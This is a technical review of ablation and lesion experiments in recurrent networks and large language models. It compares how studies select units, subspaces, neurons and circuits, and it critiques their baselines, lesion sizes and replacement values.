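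The researchers measured each unit's *task variance*, which is how much its activity varies across the stimuli of one task. A unit with high variance on a task carries information about that task's stimuli. They grouped units with similar variances across the 20 tasks, which gave about 15 clusters. They then ablated one cluster at a time by cutting all its outgoing connections, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting its units to zero.

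Ablating one cluster mainly impaired tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Another cluster compared two stimuli, whether they appeared together or were separated by a delay. The clusters thus corresponded to computations shared by several tasks rather than to individual tasks.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that one of their cluster lesions impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Within those tasks, the lesion disrupted the network's activity during the response but not during the stimulus. Neither lesion size nor task difficulty can explain this difference, because the lesion and the task were the same in both periods.

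The clearest double dissociation in the 2019 work involves two tasks in which the network receives stimuli through two input channels and must report the stronger stimulus. It should ignore the second channel in one task and the first channel in the other. Some units varied almost only in the first task, some almost only in the second, and a third group varied equally in both. Ablating the first group left the network unable to do the first task but spared the second, and ablating the second group had the reverse effect. Ablating the shared group impaired every task that involved comparing stimuli.

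The two tasks differ only in which channel matters, so they are about as well matched for difficulty as two tasks can be. The other controls are weaker because the researchers reported no random lesions of equal size, used only one replacement value, and removed each group only as a whole.

Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the *activation function*, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its activity. More than 80% of the networks that used softplus or a similar function, with no negative outputs and no upper limit, had more than five clusters. Among networks that used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of it without negative values, about 80% had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method could return. The researchers did not know why the activation function had this effect.

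### Subspaces instead of units

A network without clusters may still separate its tasks, but by combinations of units rather than by individual units. Suppose task A depends on a signal *a*, task B depends on a signal *b*, and the network has two units with activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Zeroing either unit damages both signals equally. But the two activities sum to 2*a*, so removing that combination deletes *a* and leaves *b* intact.

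Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They learned a matrix Q that converts a network's activations **h** into new coordinates **z** = Q**h**, then divided those coordinates into one block for task A, one for task B and a residual. Each block is a *subspace*, a set of directions in activation space. To ablate A's subspace, they computed **z** at every time step, set A's block to zero and converted back with the inverse of Q.

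Q can be one of three types of map, each less constrained than the last. A permutation only sorts the units into blocks. A rotation can mix units but keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit.

The difference between the last two matters when the tasks' directions are not at right angles. Suppose *a* lies along (1, 0) and *b* along (0.8, 0.6). Deleting the first coordinate removes *a* but also shrinks *b* to 60% of its length. A general linear map can remove *a* and leave *b* unchanged.

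Saha and colleagues score the results with a *double dissociation index*, or DDI:

DDI = max(min(own_A, own_B) − max(cross_A, cross_B), 0)

Here own_A is the deficit on task A from ablating A's subspace, and cross_A is the deficit on task A from ablating B's subspace. Both deficits are fractions of trials. With the deficits from the first worked example, the index is min(0.30, 0.25) − max(0.04, 0.05) = 0.20.

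This measure is positive only when both own-task deficits exceed both cross-task deficits, which guarantees a crossover between lesions. The example with one pool of units, where a small lesion harmed A and a large one harmed B, gives min(0.2, 0.9) − max(0.6, 0) = −0.4, which the formula sets to zero. An average specificity gap did not exclude this artefact.

The index has two drawbacks. Setting negative values to zero hides how badly a dissociation failed. The practical maximum also depends on the guessing rate, so it can fall below the 1 that Saha and colleagues describe as a perfect score. For example, if the intact network is right 87% of the time on a two-way choice, an ablation that reduces it to guessing produces a deficit of only 0.37.

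### From 0.00 to 0.47

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with either softplus or tanh units on 11 of these cognitive tasks. Both versions exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. The main comparison is between responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that share no computation.

| How the network was divided | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
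|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so a network responding in random directions would be correct 20% of the time. This chance level limits the dissociation index to roughly 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and the softplus networks come close to that maximum. In the tanh network, ablating the most selective units impaired the other tasks so much that no dissociation remained. Searching for a better way to sort the units raised the index only to 0.08, so a poor selection rule was not the main problem.

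A failed dissociation between sets of units is weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism. It rules out a division by individual units, at least for the sets tested. To argue that the tasks overlap, researchers would also have to look for separate subspaces and fail to find them.

Saha and colleagues also had such failures. They fitted linear maps to two other pairs of tasks and took the best result from all the settings they tried.

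| Pair of tasks | Best DDI, softplus | Best DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| No shared computation | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| One task includes the other | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Partly shared computation | 0.048 | 0.002 |

These failures also help answer an objection to the main result, that a subspace might "serve" a task only by carrying the constant input that indicates the current task. Zeroing the subspace would then just remove that instruction. The overlapping tasks also have separate instructions, but no map could dissociate them, so separate instructions alone don't seem to be enough to produce a dissociation.

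### What baseline a fitted subspace needs

Saha and colleagues fit a linear map on 256 units, with 65,536 parameters, so that each subspace contains enough information to perform its task. They also save the map every 100 training steps and keep the one that produces the most selective damage, as measured by a rough version of the index. Some apparent selectivity could come from this search alone, even though the final scores use 500 new trials per task.

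Ablating random subspaces of equal dimension is a necessary baseline but not a sufficient one. It tests whether removing any 15 dimensions, say, would have the same effect, but random subspaces, unlike the fitted one, are not chosen by a search. A fair comparison also repeats the whole fitting procedure on shuffled labels, so that the map has the same flexibility but there is no real structure to fit.

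The paper reports both baselines for a set of ten tanh networks, but not for the networks that scored 0.47. The ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, with a signal indicating which to judge. Sorting or rotating their units gave an index near zero at every subspace size, and only a general linear map separated the two judgements.

| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
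|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion subspace reduced motion judgements to chance and barely affected colour judgements. The residual, which contained most of the dimensions, mattered about equally to both, so the two judgements also share much of what they rely on.

For the baselines, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps per network, each stretching by the same amount as the fitted map but in random directions. They also refitted the map five times per network with shuffled motion and colour targets.

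| Map | DDI (mean ± SD over ten networks) |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the true targets | 0.261 ± 0.084 |
| Random, with equal stretching | 0.0009 ± 0.0004 |
| Fitted to shuffled targets | 0.010 ± 0.008 |

No baseline map did as well as the fitted map for its own network. With five refits, the p-value for a single network cannot be lower than 1/6. But if the fitted map were no better than a refit, it would rank first in all ten networks only about once in 60 million attempts. This is convincing evidence that flexibility alone does not create the dissociation.

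It does not show that the lesions were equally large. A subspace fitted to hold task information probably contains more of the network's activity than a random one, and ablation with a skewed map can even add activity. If the directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), the state (0, 1) equals 10 steps along B minus 9.95 along A. Removing A leaves the 10 steps along B, which is ten times as long as the original state. If the map is a rotation, removing a direction can never lengthen the state. The random maps can stretch states just as much, so stretching alone is a poor explanation, but Saha and colleagues do not report how far each ablation moved the activations.

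The overlapping pairs of tasks are the only comparison for the networks that scored 0.47. They are a useful check because they went through the same search, but shuffled refits would have been easy to add. Saha and colleagues also give a single figure for each type of network here, without indicating how much it varies between training runs.

Saha and colleagues also varied lesion size in the networks that judged motion and colour. The index rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions, then levelled off. They also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which shows that a direction can carry information about a task without the network depending on it.

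The paper extends the method to image and language models, but without measuring deficits. In the image model Swin-Base, Saha and colleagues checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in a "style" subspace shared its artistic style. These neighbours shared it 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the "content" subspace after sorting units alone, 7.2 times as often after a rotation and 16.1 times as often after a general linear map. With shuffled labels, the ratio stayed near 1. In the language model GPT-2 XL, syntax and meaning also separated after a rotation or a linear map, but not after sorting alone. These results only show where information lies, although the abstract describes them as dissociations under ablation. The paper names behavioural tests as a next step, such as removing the content subspace and measuring object recognition.

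Of the four controls, task difficulty is well covered, because motion and colour judgements were equally accurate and a positive index requires a crossover. The random and shuffled baselines were close to zero, but Saha and colleagues ran them only on the motion and colour networks and did not match them for activation change. They also varied the subspace size on these networks and found a stable dissociation from about 15 dimensions upwards. They used only zero as the replacement value.

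## Language, reasoning and social units in language models

Saha and colleagues found syntax and meaning in separate subspaces of a language model but did not measure the effect of removing either. Other researchers have run lesion experiments on language models, often starting from networks identified in the human brain. Neuroscientists distinguish a language network, a theory-of-mind network for reasoning about other people's thoughts, and a *multiple demand* network, which becomes more active as almost any kind of task gets harder. If a language model had counterparts of these networks, ablating one should mainly harm performance on its own kind of task.

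### Sentences and non-words

Neuroscientists find each network with a localizer, which contrasts brain activity on two sets of inputs. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the standard language localizer to 18 language models. This localizer uses 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words. The researchers recorded each unit's activation at the last token, compared the two sets with a t-test, and ranked the units by how reliably they were more active on sentences.

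Their units are the coordinates of the residual stream after each transformer block. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates after each, for a total of 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,311.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ablated the language units of ten models at four lesion sizes. As a baseline, they ablated equal numbers of random units from the rest of the model, with three draws per model. They tested the models on two grammar benchmarks and GLUE, a set of eight broader language tasks. Their preprint lists each model's scores. The intact models averaged 73.3%, and the table gives the average deficits after ablation in percentage points.

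| Units ablated | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |

Ablating the language units did more damage than ablating random ones in every model and at every lesion size. The smallest lesion is the most informative, because the largest one broke some models altogether. With 1% of units ablated, four of the ten models scored within 4 points of guessing on BLiMP, one of the grammar benchmarks, and Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Even the smallest lesion affected models very unevenly, lowering Gemma-2B's score by 24.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by only 1.6.

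These results are strong evidence that the selected units matter more than arbitrary ones. They do not show that the units serve language specifically, because the researchers did not test the same lesions on tasks other than language. The units were less active on equations and computer code than on sentences, but this does not establish that lesioning them would impair math or coding less. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, and so cannot do any task presented in words.

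*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected 5,228 neurons inside MLP blocks, 1.1% of the total, for their relation to parts of speech. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for equal numbers of random neurons in each layer. Because the two sets were matched by layer, the result makes it less likely that grammar effects of this kind come only from the layers involved. However, the measure counts any change, even one that leaves the sentence grammatical, and the comparison includes no task other than grammar.

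AlKhamissi and colleagues' language experiment includes two of the four controls, a random baseline and a severity sweep. The baseline matched the number of units but not their layers, and the sweep showed a large gap at all four lesion sizes. The experiment used only zero as a replacement value, which may have caused some of the deficit. Hanna and colleagues see this risk in zero ablation generally. The experiment had only one kind of task, so it could not match difficulty between tasks.

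### Reasoning and social units

The same study looked for the other two networks in ten instruction-tuned models. The localizer for multiple demand units contrasted 100 hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers up to 20). The localizer for theory-of-mind units contrasted ten stories about people's false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or other records.

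The researchers tested the first set of units on a four-option version of MATH and the second on ToMi, which asks two-option questions about stories in which someone may have moved an object while a character was away. These are the average deficits over the ten models, calculated from the scores in the preprint.

| Units and test | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple demand, 1%, MATH | 3.2 | 1.8 |
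| Theory of mind, 1%, ToMi | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Theory of mind, 2%, ToMi | 8.7 | 7.6 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues call the results mixed and report specialised reasoning units in three models and specialised social units in four. The averages give weaker evidence of specialisation than these counts do, especially for the social units.

The individual models also give little support to the researchers' expectation that multiple demand lesions would do more harm on harder questions. The researchers name Phi-3.5-Mini as one of three models with this pattern, but in their table its deficit shrinks from 14.0 points on the easiest level to 4.6 on the hardest. Intact Phi scored 52% on the easiest questions and 32% on the hardest, and guessing would give 25%, so its score on the hard questions could not fall far. Another of the three, LLaMA-2-13B, also had little room to fall, because it averaged only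 29.4% before the lesion. It averaged 25.5% afterward, which is almost chance.

On ToMi, a change in response bias can look like a loss of social reasoning. Intact Phi correctly answered 50.6% of false-belief questions and 86.4% of true-belief questions. Ablating its social units changed these scores to 17.8% and 98.5%, so the ablated model nearly always gave the object's real location. Ablating random units had nearly the same effect, with scores of 17.8% and 96.9%.

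Ten stories per condition is also very few for choosing among 100,000 or more units. Even if no unit had a real preference, 1% of them would reach a t-value of about 2.55 by chance, so each unit in the top 1% would look selective when taken alone.

The baseline for these units was again three random samples of the same number of units. The researchers tried two lesion sizes for theory of mind and one for multiple demand, used only zero as the replacement value, and did not test either set on the other's task.

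### A larger test of the same localizers

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), a group that included two of the original researchers, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They kept both localizers but tested the social units on three benchmarks and the multiple demand units on three others, two of which included images. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from 15 random draws and from the 1% of units with the lowest activation.

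Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top or random units. On all three social benchmarks, ablating units from the maths localizer lowered accuracy more than ablating units from the social localizer.

A lack of significance across 5 or 11 models is weak evidence that there is no effect. The two reversals are harder to dismiss, though the one on MATH may result from how the units were selected. Coordinates of the residual stream can be negative, so if "lowest" means most negative, those units are far from zero and zeroing them is a large lesion.

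The maths localizer is probably the main problem with the other reversal. Both of its conditions are arithmetic, so it excludes any unit that is equally active on 7 + 15 and 151 + 192, even if every sum depends on that unit. The units it selects may respond to effort, or just to three-digit numbers. Ablating them harmed MATH performance no more than ablating random units, which is evidence against the localizer. The harm to difficult social questions is not, because if the localizer did find a counterpart of the human multiple demand network, which serves hard tasks of many kinds, ablating it should cause that harm. The result would then count against a separate social system.

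Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the stimuli. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) replaces the easy sums with questions about stories, and finds 586 units that respond more to arithmetic. This contrast keeps units used for arithmetic of any difficulty, but it also includes units that merely respond to digits. The result concerns only selectivity and does not show whether ablating these units would harm mathematics more than other tasks.

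Jamaa and colleagues used the best random baseline of any localizer study here, and ablating the target units did no more damage than ablating random ones. Task difficulty cannot explain that reversal, because they compared two sets of units on the same social benchmarks. They tested only one lesion size and one replacement value.

### More stories, and a test of shared social units

*On Emergent Social World Models* addresses the shortage of stimuli with four localizers containing 1,400 items, which GPT-5 wrote from material that neuroscientists had used in brain scanners. The items cover false beliefs and desires, deception and irony, moral intent, and economic games. In one pair from the games set, the same story ends with a question about either why a player rejected an offer or how much money the player will have, which makes the contrast much tighter than one between two different stories.

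The researchers zeroed up to 1% of the units in 20 models and measured performance on theory of mind, pragmatics and two general language benchmarks. They predicted that ablating social units would reduce performance on theory of mind and pragmatics but not on the general language benchmarks. The table gives the estimated falls in log-odds, averaged over models and localizers, with 95% credible intervals.

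| Comparison | Theory of mind | Pragmatics | General language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model minus social ablation | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Control ablation minus social ablation | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | not part of the predictions |

A fall of 0.25 in log-odds would take a model from 70% to about 64.5%. By subtraction, the control ablation accounts for 0.19 of the 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.23 of the 0.30 on pragmatics, or about three-quarters of each fall. The remaining quarter is small but credible and comes mainly from the localizers for beliefs and for economic games.

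The evidence that general language was spared is weaker than the estimate of 0.13 suggests, because that estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no harm or with more harm than to theory of mind. The data also did not support the paper's prediction of a larger effect on pragmatics than on general language. The study therefore offers some evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share units, but no evidence that those units are specifically social.

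In a further test on 13 of the models, ablation with most of the localizers did the most damage to entity tracking, in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and must identify what is in one of them. Following a false-belief story also requires keeping track of where objects are, so the units may track objects rather than mental states.

*On Emergent Social World Models* adds to the uncertainty through its choice of control units. It describes them as the least active but selects those with the smallest difference between target and control stories, so they could include units that are highly active on everything. The study uses no random draws, no sweep and only one replacement value, zero. It tested each model only on social and pragmatic datasets where the intact model beat chance, which reduces floor effects but does not match the tasks for difficulty.

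### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues used a different division, between *formal* competence (getting the form of language right) and *functional* competence (using language to reason, recall facts or understand people). They studied five tasks of each kind in five language models. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform the task when counterfactual ablation replaces everything else.

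The first of two comparisons between the circuits measured overlap, the share of connections that two circuits have in common. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as expected if the network were divided between the two kinds of task. But the formal-task circuits also overlapped little with each other, so there was no sign of a single language region.

The second comparison measured *cross-task faithfulness*, or how well one task's circuit performs another task. It did show a division, with both formal and functional circuits performing other tasks of their own type better than tasks of the other type.

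The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every shared connection equally. If two circuits each have 1,000 connections and share 100 of them, their overlap is 100 out of 1,900, or about 5%. But if those 100 account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit could still perform the other's task fairly well.

This tests whether units are sufficient, whereas an ordinary lesion tests whether they are necessary. Comparing several circuits on one task holds difficulty fixed. The main comparison is between task circuits. It includes no size-matched random circuits, second replacement value or sweep of circuit sizes, so it does not show how much the division depends on those choices.

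### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest dissociations so far. The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

Every problem x has a partner x̃ with a different answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each MLP neuron, the researchers calculated

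attribution = (a(x) − a(x̃)) · g

where a is the neuron's activation and g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer rises with that activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two problems *and* affects the answer. They selected the top 0.1% of positively scoring neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed a different task, replacing each activation with its value on the partner problem. This test is stricter than usual because they never tested a set of neurons on the task used to select it. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

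| Domain | Own neurons, own domain | Own neurons, other domains | Other domains' neurons, own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning has the most weight in the average within-domain deficit of 25.9 points. Its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains, and many of them are closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average to 19.1 points, which is still far above the deficits across domains.

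Task difficulty does not explain these results well. Average accuracy ranged only from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in formal reasoning and language, and the researchers kept only problems that the model solved in both versions. More importantly, the first and last columns of the table compare lesions within the same tasks, and they show a crossover that one shared resource could not produce. Scores on language tasks fall 20.4 points when language neurons are lesioned and barely change when the others are, while scores on formal tasks fall 32.0 points with lesions to formal neurons and 1.9 with lesions to the others.

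The social result is much less secure. Its two comparisons are in the expected direction but are not significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Ablating social neurons reduced performance on social tasks only about twice as much as ablating neurons from other domains.

AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units can do nothing, but Han and colleagues disrupted agreement and word endings by ablating language neurons while lowering scores in other domains by less than half a point. The two studies evidently use "language units" for very different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare sentences with non-words, which differ in nearly every respect, including whether they mean anything, while Han and colleagues compare phrases such as "the key" and "the keys", which differ in only one.

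### Lesion size and replacement value

Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. These averages give the four domains equal weight.

| Neurons ablated | Within domain | Across domains | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

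Han and colleagues conclude from the falling ratio that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking. This is plausible, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues' grammar units also lost most of their advantage over random units when the lesion grew to 5%. But the difference in points rises with lesion size, so whether selectivity weakens depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. The dissociation appears at every lesion size tested.

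The researchers also compared three replacement values in the same model. Each cell gives the deficit in the neurons' own domain, then the deficit in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

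About three-quarters of the formal deficit disappears with mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do the most damage, since it steers the model towards a wrong answer.

Counterfactual ablation also tends to make the deficits across domains small, because it changes a neuron's activation only by the difference between its values on two versions of a problem. The prompts "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar should have nearly the same activation on both. Replacing one value with the other therefore hardly lesions the neuron, and a low deficit on arithmetic is to be expected.

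Mean and zero ablation do not have this built-in bias, so they are more convincing tests. Under these methods, deficits within domains are still 2.5 to 13 times as large as deficits in other domains, so the dissociation does not depend on counterfactual values. However, it is much smaller than the headline result suggests, at less than 2 points for physical and social reasoning under mean ablation.

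The main text and supplement contain no random-neuron baseline. The neurons selected for other domains partly fill this gap, because each set contains the same number of neurons and all of them matter for something. They test the claim of specificity better than random neurons would, but ablation moves their activations on the tested task by a different amount than it moves the target neurons' activations. A random baseline matched for that movement would be a useful addition.

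Han and colleagues ran three of the four controls, leaving out the random baseline. They balanced accuracy and found crossovers, and the pattern held at four lesion sizes and with three replacement values, though only in one model.

### Could shared prompts explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain often have similar prompt formats. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which asks for the physical outcome in several contexts, gives two solved examples and leaves the third answer blank. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples. If neurons that process a template count as important for every task that uses it, those tasks will share neurons whether or not they require the same reasoning.

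The attribution formula removes the simplest case of this problem, because a neuron that responds only to the template has the same activation on both versions of a question and so scores zero. But a model could solve all seven physical tasks by judging which example the new case resembles and copying its label. The neurons involved would have different activations on the two versions, and they would contribute to all seven tasks without being involved in physical reasoning.

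Han and colleagues tested whether prompt similarity could explain the domains. Grouping tasks by shared neurons recovered the four domains with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping them by each of four measures of prompt similarity gave scores of 0.04 to 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their prompt similarity would predict. These checks cover the prompts' vocabulary and meaning, but not the procedure a template may lead the model to use. They also test neuron overlap rather than the deficits caused by ablation.

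They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which did well on the language tasks but failed the others. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Since GPT-2 received the same prompts, the text alone cannot create the domains. This does not rule out label copying, because a model too weak to reason about the problems may also be too weak to use the examples.

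A direct test would ablate neurons from the physical tasks with two examples, then compare the deficits on social tasks with two examples to those on social tasks in other formats. If the shared template matters, the deficits should be larger on the social tasks with two examples. Ablating the physical neurons does more damage outside their own domain than ablating any of the other three sets does. This is compatible with an effect of the shared template, but it could equally mean that physical and social reasoning have something in common.

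### Why the studies disagree

Han and colleagues found sharp divisions where Jamaa and colleagues found none. The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because both studies included Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

The method of selecting units is a more likely reason. A localizer selects units by activation alone, so it can pick ones that respond strongly to a story but have no influence on the answer. Suppose one unit's activation differs by 5 between conditions but does not affect the output score, while another's differs by 0.5 and raises the output score by 2 for each increase of 1 in activation. A localizer may rank the first unit higher. Attribution gives the first a value of 0 and the second a value of 1.

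Attribution does not guarantee a stable answer, though. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used it to select neurons for English and Chinese in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17, but the English neurons were not reliably selective, and a different attribution measure reversed this asymmetry. The interaction was still positive in every model, which again shows why both of its bracketed terms must be positive.

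The lesioned units also differ in kind. The top 1% of Llama-3-8B's residual stream and the top 0.1% of Mistral-Small-24B's neurons both contain 1,311 units. Zeroing a neuron removes one contribution to the residual stream, while zeroing a coordinate of the stream removes the sum of contributions from every earlier layer, whatever task they serve. A network could have separate neurons for mathematics and social reasoning that all write to the same few thousand coordinates, and lesioning those coordinates would then not reveal the separation. Li and Subramani likewise found large specificity gaps for neurons and small ones for whole heads and MLP blocks. Jamaa and colleagues themselves recommend looking inside the blocks.

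The choice of stimuli affects the results because localizer studies select units using one kind of material and test them on another. Units that distinguish large sums from small ones, for example, are tested for their effect on geometry and probability problems. Han and colleagues selected neurons using tasks much closer to the ones they tested, which gave them a better chance of finding an effect, but some of their findings may apply only to those families of tasks.

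Scoring may explain some of the remaining difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer. A damaged model may still assign the highest probability to the right answer but fail to write it properly. Any lesion can cause this kind of failure, which would make target and control units look more alike. Running both selection methods on the same neurons, in one of the four shared models and with one scoring rule, would show how much of the disagreement comes from selection alone.

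## Task circuits and language-specific neurons

One possible reason Han and colleagues found sharp divisions and Jamaa and colleagues found none is that they studied different kinds of unit. Li and Subramani kept the models, tasks and selection methods fixed and changed only the kind of unit, from whole attention heads and MLP blocks to individual MLP neurons.

### Circuits for six tasks

The five models, which have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The first three of the six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and the names task that Xu also used. In the fourth, the model reads which colours some objects have and picks the right label from a list of answers. The last two are the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice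 science questions.

For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples and paired each with a corrupted version that has a different answer. They then used an attribution method to score every unit by its change in activation times its estimated effect on the answer, much as Han and colleagues did. They kept the top 10% of units for each example, and a task's circuit consists of the units kept in at least half of the examples. They set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

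They used two attribution methods to estimate each unit's effect on the answer. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input. RelP uses a modified gradient that passes credit for the answer back from layer to layer without losing any. The choice of method strongly affected which units ended up in a circuit. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had 23% of their combined units in common, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common.

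### The capacity-conserved control

Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a *capacity-conserved control*, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and blocks. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. The specificity gap, in percentage points, tests whether a task depends more on its own circuit than on the other five. The table averages over models and tasks.

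| Units and attribution method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Ablating circuits of heads and blocks reduced accuracy more than the control ablation did on every task except Boolean logic. The models had little accuracy to lose on that task, since it has two possible answers and one model scored only 57% before ablation.

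The figure of 0.56 is weak evidence because the control could not match the circuit as its definition requires. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply that every EAP-IG circuit of this kind contained more than half of its model's MLP blocks, so no set from outside the circuit could match it. The controls must have had fewer MLP blocks than the circuits. Because these blocks are much larger than heads, this difference probably explains some of the extra damage from ablating the circuits. RelP selected fewer blocks. In the two Gemma models, its circuits leave enough for an exact match, and their necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08. This comparison is only suggestive, because RelP also selected different units.

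The neuron control does not have this problem because hundreds of thousands of neurons lie outside each circuit. A necessity of about 0.5 is good evidence that the selected neurons matter more than arbitrary ones.

### Why the gap is small for blocks and large for neurons

MLP blocks also explain most of the difference in specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is about 24 units. EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks highest on nearly every task in this model, so the circuits had to be almost the same. Those for Boolean logic and the names task were identical, and ablating identical circuits cannot produce a specificity gap. The 0.7-point gap is therefore good evidence that the method failed to isolate separate parts. It is weak evidence that the tasks share their computations, because a block of several thousand neurons can contain separate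 neurons for each task.

The RelP gap averages 5.4 points across the five models, but it is 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into units that both tasks used and units that only one used, then ablated each group separately. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the units exclusive to addition removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. Evidently, ablating whole heads and blocks can harm one task much more than others if that task is unusual enough.

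The names task is an exception in the other direction, since ablating its neuron circuit did not lower accuracy. The intact models scored 100%, so a ceiling effect could have hidden some damage. In a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the features that scored highest on each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from sentence to sentence. This seems to explain the result better than a ceiling effect does.

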